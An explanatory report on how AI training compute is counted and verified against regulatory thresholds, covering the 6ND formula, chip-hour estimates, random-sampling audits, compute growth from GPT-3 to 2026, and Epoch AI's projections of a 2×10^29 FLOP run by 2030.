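# Compute thresholds for frontier AI training runs: how training compute has grown and what can still be verified

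## How training compute is counted and what it means to check the count

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Nearly all of it is addition and multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, so it is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Large runs take more than 10^25 FLOP. Researchers use the total as a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and lawmakers have begun to attach duties to models whose training exceeds a compute threshold. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. Anyone who enforces such a threshold needs to know how developers calculate their totals and what it would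 take to detect a wrong one.

FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a speed, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. NVIDIA lists the peak speed of its H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format BF16. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta presented in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Notation varies between papers. "FLOPs" usually means the total and "FLOPS" the speed, and some papers give totals in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64×10^19 FLOP.

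### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

There are two ways to estimate a run, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes both. One starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits the approximation to Kaplan and colleagues (2020).

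The six has a simple origin. In the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. It calculates two sets of derivatives, each about as expensive as the forward pass, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, multiplies the forward cost by three. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives

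6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta published.

The formula's largest omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. The GPT-3 paper leaves it out because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. NVIDIA's fuller count for Llama 3.1 405B is 2.17×10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% above 6ND. At that rate, the whole run would come to 4.1×10^25 FLOP. The gap widens with longer sequences, and at 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used in pretraining, NVIDIA's formula gives more than twice as many FLOP per token as 6ND. Meta trained on long sequences only in a late stage of some 800 billion tokens, so this adds at most about 7% to the total.

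Other omissions are a matter of convention. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, counts matrix, convolution and attention operations but leaves out normalization, elementwise operations and the optimizer's updates, which adjust each weight at the end of a batch. Leaving out the optimizer's updates hardly changes the count for a large run. With 16 million tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take about 96 million FLOP per weight, and the optimizer's update takes perhaps a few dozen.

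N needs more care in mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. Counting all the parameters would overstate the model's training compute, possibly several times over.

The other method requires no knowledge of the model at all:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

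Utilization is the speed that the chips reach in practice divided by their peak speed. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for memory and for one another; Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs. Meta gives the training time of Llama 3.1 405B as 30.84 million H100-hours. If every chip had run at its BF16 peak throughout, that would have come to

(30.84×10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989×10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

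Dividing 3.8×10^25 by this gives a utilization of about 35%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38–43%, but that range describes chips while they train, whereas the H100-hours presumably include time lost to failures and restarts. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the speed Meta reports for its main configuration, NVIDIA's fuller count of 4.1×10^25 FLOP would take 28.7 million H100-hours. That is 93% of the hours reported, which fits Meta's statement that effective training time was "higher than 90%". The two quite separate sets of numbers therefore agree to within a few percent, though this may be partly luck, since Meta's hours could also include work after pretraining.

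That agreement depends on knowing N and D. A verifier who sees only the chips and the hours has to guess the utilization. The 30% that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend for language models gives 3.3×10^25 FLOP, and 50% gives 5.5×10^25. The number format matters even more, because an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 16-bit operation does. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8, and at the 43% utilization that NVIDIA measured for this model in FP8, the same chip-hours would give 9.4×10^25 FLOP. The hours alone therefore leave the total uncertain by a factor of nearly three, while the EU guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

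### Which operations belong to the total

Developers train a model in phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Inference* is using a model to produce output. It needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and runs on the same chips as training.

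For Llama 3.1 405B, the choice of which training phases to count makes little difference to the total. Meta did six rounds of post-training (its word for all training after pretraining), and fine-tuning took at most 9,000 steps at a time, compared with more than a million steps of pretraining. If a rule counted only pretraining, a developer that relies more on reinforcement learning could move a good part of its compute out of the count without using any less.

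The boundary between training and inference is also blurred. Meta had its models write 10 to 30 answers to each of many prompts, kept the best and trained on those. Writing the answers is inference, but its only purpose is training. Meta also used its 405B model to improve the smaller models in the family. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 7×10^23 FLOP to pretrain, and whether its total should also include some of the 405B model's 3.8×10^25 FLOP depends on the counting rule. The European Commission's guidelines count pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

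Even when the phases are settled, the formula for a phase can be wrong. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) calculates the compute of a reinforcement learning phase by counting the backward pass for training tokens but not for evaluation tokens, which is sensible. But it uses NVIDIA's coefficients, which already include the backward pass, and its formula as printed then multiplies by four for training tokens. The result is four times NVIDIA's figure for the same work. An honest developer could make this mistake, and a reviewer could find it by reading the method, without inspecting any chips.

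### The prover, the verifier and what they disagree about

Work on checking such claims borrows the roles of prover and verifier from cryptography. The prover trains models and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier wants to find out whether it does. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers a government overseeing companies on its own territory and states overseeing each other under a treaty. He assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The prover also has legitimate secrets, including its weights, data and training settings, so the verifier cannot simply copy everything.

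To check a compute threshold, a verifier has to establish that a declared run is as described, that its compute total is right, and that the developer has no undeclared run. Each of these can fail while the others hold. A developer could describe its model and data truthfully but leave out the last 3.6 of 15.6 trillion tokens. Every record it handed over would be genuine, but the total would be 23% too low. A developer could also declare one run completely and train a second, undeclared model on other chips nearby. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, of which pretraining used up to 16,000. Nothing suggests that Meta hid anything, but a verifier with a perfect account of the 16,000 still wouldn't know how the other 8,000 were used.

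The total is also hard to check because chips perform operations that 6ND does not count. Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. This can add a whole extra forward pass, so that the chips perform 8ND operations in a run counted as 6ND. Meta avoided this on its 8,192-token sequences, but it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and after an interruption a run repeats whatever it had done since its last saved state. A verifier who compares declared operations with those the chips performed must allow for repetition, and a cheating prover could claim that a hidden run was repetition. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison "compute accounting" and treats duplicated operations as one of its difficulties. It also divides the search for undeclared runs into accounting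 for every chip in a known data centre and making sure that no data centre is hidden.

### How much one record covers

All of this checking works on records, and a record can cover a single addition or a whole building. The size of the unit is the granularity of the check. For the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B the levels look roughly like this:

| Unit of record | Number in the run | FLOP in one unit |
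|---|---|---|
| Operation | 3.8×10^25 | 1 |
| Matrix multiplication | about 5×10^12 | about 8×10^12 |
| Training step | about 1.15 million | up to 3.9×10^19 |
| Checkpoint | as many as the operator saves | depends on the interval |
| Chip | up to 16,384 | about 2.3×10^21 |
| Facility | 1 | 3.8×10^25 |

The count of matrix multiplications assumes that each of the model's 126 layers has seven weight matrices, that each matrix requires one forward and two backward multiplications, and that sequences are 8,192 tokens long. Splitting the matrices among chips would multiply the count. A training step is one update of the weights from one batch of data. The number of steps is calculated from Meta's batch sizes, which rose from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens.

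A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights and the optimizer's values at one moment of training. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run when a chip fails. Meta's checkpoints ranged from 1 MB to 4 GB per chip. A verifier can also use checkpoints to check training one stretch at a time. Given two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them, the verifier can repeat the training from the first and see whether it produces the second.

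Hashes let a verifier rely on checkpoints it doesn't hold. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, often 32 bytes long regardless of the data's size. Changing one bit of a checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The prover can therefore hand over the hash today and keep the checkpoint. If the verifier later demands the checkpoint, perhaps inside a secure facility that both sides trust, it can hash the file and check that the two hashes match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A prover could still invent a checkpoint and hash it, so the verifier also has to examine the contents to find out whether the checkpoint is genuine.

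### What random checks catch

Examining everything is expensive, so most proposals have the verifier pick records at random. Let q be the share of records that are false. A random pick lands on a true record with probability 1 − q, and k independent picks all land on true records with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which a fraction q = 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks k = 3,200 of them. The probability that the verifier finds no false record is (0.999)^3,200, or about 0.04, so it catches the prover with a probability of about 96%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching the prover takes about 3/q checks, which is 300 if one record in a hundred is false and 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

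The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks are as effective for a trillion records as for a million. This is the main reason to hope that verification can keep up with growing runs. The work each check takes depends on the granularity of the records. For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 3,200 training steps would take about 0.3% of the run's compute, while checking 3,200 chips would mean checking a fifth of the chips used.

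The formula assumes that the prover commits to its records before the verifier picks which ones to check, and that the prover cannot predict the picks. It also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes one only half the time, q/2 replaces q, and the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The verifier can sample only the records that the prover hands over, so sampling cannot find a run that left no records. Finding such a run takes independent evidence of what the chips were doing.

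If q is held fixed, the amount of compute that can be hidden grows with the run. In a run of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 0.1% is 3.8×10^22 FLOP. In a run a hundred times larger, the same share is 3.8×10^24 FLOP, enough for a tenth of another Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier who cares about a fixed amount of hidden compute therefore has to lower q as runs grow, and k rises in proportion unless each record grows as well. If only one of the 1.15 million training steps is false, the verifier has to check 95% of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

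## The measured record, from GPT-3 to the largest known runs of 2026

Between May 2020 and July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, from 3.1×10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 to about 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Both figures come from Epoch AI, whose database of AI models is the main public record of training compute. The record is weakest for the largest runs, because their developers have mostly stopped disclosing the details.

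| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | published model and data sizes |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | published model and data sizes |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | outside estimate |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Meta's own figure |
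| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 | outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | outside estimate, from xAI's statements |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | outside inference |

Anyone can recalculate the training compute of GPT-3 and PaLM with the 6ND formula. Of the later developers in the table, only Meta has published enough for readers to do the same for its models.

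### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

For a closed model, an estimator usually has to work from chips and time. GPT-4.5 shows how this goes. Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster than about the model, so it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. At the H100's 16-bit peak and a utilization of 35%, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours imply, they give

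63,000 × (122 × 86,400 seconds) × (989×10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.35 ≈ 2.3×10^26 FLOP,

close to the 2.1×10^26 in the table. With the low end of both ranges and 30% utilization, the result is 0.9×10^26. With the high ends and 50%, it is 7×10^26. All three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. If their errors are independent, and if 30–50% is also a 10th-to-90th percentile range, the total has an 80% interval of roughly a factor of 1.8 either way, or about 1.3 to 4.2×10^26 FLOP. Even this assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and any 8-bit work would raise the total.

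Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and chip-hours used to train Grok 4 largely from xAI's public statements. It describes those statements as often vague and warns that its estimates are significantly uncertain.

Errors of this size affect a growth rate much less, because they are spread over several years of growth. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by about 4.2× a year. If Grok 4 used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the rate would be 4.9×, and if it used half as much, 3.7×. An error shared by all the recent estimates would be more serious than an error about one model, and Epoch AI assumes in its fits that there is no shared error.

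### Where the fivefold rate comes from

Training compute for frontier language models is usually said to have grown by 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline numbers updated in November 2026, gives this figure with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Over five years, growth at the low end of that interval would multiply compute by about 1,000, and growth at the high end by nearly 7,800.

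To get such a rate, an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log10(C) = a + b × t

Here t is the publication date in years, and compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. For frontier language models b is about 0.7, which means compute grows about 5× a year.

The choice of models affects the estimated growth rate more than the fitting method does. Epoch AI defines a frontier language model as one that ranked among the five largest by training compute when it was released. This definition excludes the many small models released every month and prevents a single record-breaking model from determining the slope. In Epoch AI's September 2025 table, the five largest were Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2×10^25 FLOP) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was almost two years old. A new model needed more than 5.0×10^25 FLOP to count as a frontier model.

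The top-five rule probably also explains why Epoch AI says the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, while the step from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was only 1,600-fold. When GPT-3 came out, the next largest language model, Google's Meena, had used about a third as much compute, and the rest of the top five had used only 2 to 3×10^22 FLOP each. A line through the top five therefore starts well below GPT-3 and rises more.

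The longer series, which shows growth of 4.4× a year since 2010, covers a much broader set of models. Epoch AI calculates it from 428 "notable" models, though the regression on the same page gives a slightly higher rate of 4.7× (90% interval 4.3× to 5.2×). A model is notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark, historical importance or significant use. The set includes image classifiers, game players and protein models, and publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of their compute. For example, GPT-4 and the video model VideoMAE V2 both came out in March 2023, but VideoMAE V2 had used less than a two-thousandth as much compute. The fivefold rate is more relevant to a compute threshold, because only the largest runs cross it.

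Starting the trend in 2020 also avoids treating a temporary catch-up by language models as lasting growth. In a study of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models as a group had grown by 9.5× a year since 2017. The largest of them caught up with the biggest systems elsewhere in AI around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release, and growth in the largest models then slowed to about 5.0× a year (90% interval 3.1× to 7.3×).

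The same study shows that measured growth in training compute depends on whether the compute used to generate training data is counted. Among frontier models of all kinds, growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2× a year, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind. Most of their compute went into simulated games that generated training data. With both included, growth after 2018 was 3.3× a year.

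Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP at the time of GPT-4 and 4×10^25 at the time of Gemini Ultra, while 5× a year gives 3×10^25 and 8×10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for both models fall within these ranges, but this is a weak test of the rates because both models were already in the study's data. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out a year after the data ended. For July 2025, the two rates predict 3.7×10^26 and 1.2×10^27 FLOP. Grok 4's 5×10^26 also falls within that range, closer to the lower figure.

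### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for frontier models since 2018:

| Component | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× |

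Together, the growth rates for chip numbers, training time and chip speed multiply to about 3.6× a year. This is somewhat less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI finds for training compute directly, because different models are missing from each series. On a logarithmic scale, chip numbers account for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the remaining quarter or so. Among the top five models alone, chip numbers account for nearly half. Utilization may also have improved by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

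For language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown more slowly, by 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×, from 38 models), and there are economic limits to how long a run can usefully last. If total compute grows by 5× a year, training time by 1.4× and chip speed by 1.4×, the number of chips has to grow by about 2.5× a year.

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5 were both trained on the H100, so chip speed doesn't explain the difference in their training compute. Meta's chip-hours for Llama amount to about 78 days on 16,384 chips. The midpoints of the ranges for GPT-4.5 imply about 3.9 times as many chips for about 1.6 times as long.

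Training costs have risen more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more compute than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Together, these rates would increase training compute 5.2× a year, which is close to the fivefold trend, though the two estimates cover slightly different years.

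### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 broke a pattern in which training compute grew roughly a hundredfold with each numbered GPT model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. A similar increase would have taken GPT-5 to around 10^27 FLOP, the figure Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also gives. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which would put it at no more than about ten times GPT-4.

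OpenAI had found a better use for its compute than more pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, the first reasoning models appeared, trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. With the new techniques, tripling the post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gets the same result for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

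This explains how a smaller run did as well as GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experimentation, and experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to produce all the attempts it learns from. Good training tasks also take time to design. Meanwhile, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one. This account is plausible, but it consists of an outsider's guesses about OpenAI's motives.

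Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 3.4×10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and a total of 4.0×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on top of it. By this rough measure, the additional training was about 15% of R1's total, up from the 1% or so that had been normal for post-training.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It cites an estimate that reasoning training can grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months. After that, further gains require much larger runs, since tripling post-training compute doubles the total. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or training tasks prevented it. Outsiders still can't check this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra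 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led its index of model capabilities in November 2026, but nobody appears to have published a training-compute estimate for either.

GPT-5 has little or no effect on the fivefold trend. The top-five rule excludes it if it used less than 5.0×10^25 FLOP; otherwise it is one of several frontier models and lowers the trend line slightly. The trend can therefore keep rising while the best models come from smaller runs. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by more than 50. Llama 4 Behemoth used about 1.6 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not clearly outperform the best competing models.

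More compute still tends to produce a better model when the training method stays the same, but comparing totals across methods can now mislead. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding, search and other useful tasks with less total training compute, so a regulator who ranked the two by FLOP would have put them in the wrong order. If the tenfold saving is even roughly right, a fixed number of FLOP also produces a more capable model than it did in 2023.

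### The missing runs of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing by 5× a year, it would have reached about 3.5×10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained models of that size and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their compute. The public record fits either explanation. Informal guesses for the largest closed models of 2026 go a little above 10^27 FLOP, which would mean that compute was still growing, but by less than 5× a year.

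This also affects the interval of 4× to 6×, which reflects only the scatter among models that have a compute estimate. A model without one is left out of the fit, however large it is, and a smaller model may take its place in the top five.

The few public facts about Grok 5 leave its training compute very uncertain. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 stock-market filing in which SpaceX, now the owner of Grok, says it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II, its data centre in Memphis. The quoted passage gives no FLOP figure. By November, Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity as equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Running all of it for 100 days at 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak would yield about 4.5×10^27 FLOP, nine times Grok 4's total. But the site may have been smaller in May, and the same filing says SpaceX had begun renting capacity at its two Colossus sites to Anthropic.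 If Grok 5 got a tenth of the November capacity for 100 days, it would use slightly less compute than Grok 4.

### Total compute, which is harder to hide

A developer's electricity use, data centres and cloud bills are easier to trace than its individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses them to estimate the total computing capacity that five leading developers have for research, training and inference. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over time: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. Computing capacity rose faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

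To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year resemble the mix Nvidia was selling, and it divides the added power by what each type of chip draws once installed. It also allows for rounding and for a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overheads. The result for the end of 2025 has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending agrees well with this, giving 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

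The other developers are harder to estimate. The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That figure implies that Anthropic had about 75% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, although Anthropic's cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share chips with their parent companies, and their 90% intervals span a factor of about 1.6 either way. Still, these totals are better known than GPT-4.5's training compute, for which a factor of 1.8 covers only 80% of the plausible range.

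Spending can be followed into 2026. OpenAI's cloud compute cost $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. The largest single data centre is visible as well, and Epoch AI finds that its capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These series all grow more slowly than the fivefold trend:

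| Series | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2023 to 2026 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | about 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | latest trend, November 2026 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

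A developer's total computing capacity limits how large a training run it could have done in secret. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 35% of 16-bit peak, would have performed about 9×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the training compute of Grok 4. OpenAI therefore had more than enough capacity for a run larger than any on record.

OpenAI may not have carried out such a run, because training is only one use of the chips. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produced its models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. GPT-5's final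 run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers put a growing share of the world's chips into each run. This is still possible because the leading developers control less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects their share to rise within a few years. Once it is much larger, the growth of their compute will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

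## The projected run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030

A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a developer could probably train at this scale by the end of the decade. The figure extrapolates the trend at the time. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and six years of growth at 4.1× a year gives 1.8×10^29. Epoch AI then examined whether shortages of power, chips or data, or delays inside a very large cluster, would prevent training compute from reaching that level. It left open whether anyone would pay for the run.

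| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 | 5×10^28 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 2×10^29 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 | 7×10^29 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 3×10^30 |
| Latency | delays of 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 | 2×10^31 |

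The ranges are 80% intervals, and the last column is the geometric mean of the two ends. Power is the first limit because its range has the lowest mean, which for several sites equals the projected run. But the ranges overlap a lot. The data range starts below the chip range, so a developer could run short of data before chips if the data limit is near the low end of its range.

### Power and chips

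Epoch AI worked out the power that the run would need by scaling up Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings that to about 1,700 watts, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long:

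27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The largest power plant in the United States, at the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

The estimate of supply is much less certain. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would take them to 90 GW in 2030. Epoch AI expected uses other than AI to need 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company gets a third of this and puts 80% of its share into one run, the run has about 8 GW. The calculation gives AI only the capacity left over from other uses, so the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 10% a year the run would get about 3 GW, and at 20% about 16 GW.

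More money could ease the power constraint. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI calculated that even a developer that paid for its own power plants would spend only about 40% as much on power as on chips. New transmission lines, however, take about ten years, and new plants have recently waited about five years to connect to the grid. Epoch AI still considered power easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and a determined company could plan three to five years ahead.

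High-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins it to the processor limited chip production in 2024. Silicon wafers did not, since Nvidia's H100s took only about 5% of the output of the relevant production lines at TSMC, their manufacturer. Epoch AI projected that chip output would grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44%. It assumed that one developer would hold 10–40% of the world's stock and use about 80% of that for training. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP.

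### Data and latency

Data is the least certain of the four constraints, mainly because nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to. Epoch AI used the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind language model, under which training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute. By this rule, the 2030 run needs about 820 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a run of 7.5×10^28 FLOP. The internet also holds some 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens possible. The top of its range also assumes that developers train on the same data ten times.

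Latency sets a minimum training time that adding chips cannot reduce. Each batch of data passes forwards and then backwards through the model's layers, and a layer can't start until the one before it has finished. Epoch AI estimated that chips within a single server need at least 110 microseconds per layer for both passes, and that chips spread over many servers need about 400. The model in the 2030 run would have roughly 420 layers by Epoch AI's scaling formula, and training it on batches of 60 million tokens would take about 14 million batches. At 400 microseconds per layer, the delays add up to 26 days, which is short enough to fit within a run lasting several months.

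### What changed after 2024

Epoch AI's 2025 report for Google DeepMind, *AI in 2030*, still projects a run of about 10^29 FLOP but no longer assumes that runs will get much longer. It cites recent reports that frontier training has settled at around two months. Shorter runs need more chips at once and therefore more power. Without the threefold lengthening, the calculation above gives 17 GW, while *AI in 2030* extrapolates from the power use of past runs and gets about 10 GW.

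*Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 GW. It assumes that run length will grow by 10–20% a year, down from 26–50% in the past. The paper forecasts demand and doesn't model in detail whether anyone can supply that much power. However, it considers more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States plausible by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the earlier projection. If one run could still get about a quarter of the total, it would have 13 GW.

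The chip forecast has held up so far. Under the forecast, the number of chips grows by 30–100% a year and their speed by 44%, so the computing power sold should grow by 1.9× to 2.9× a year. It has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024.

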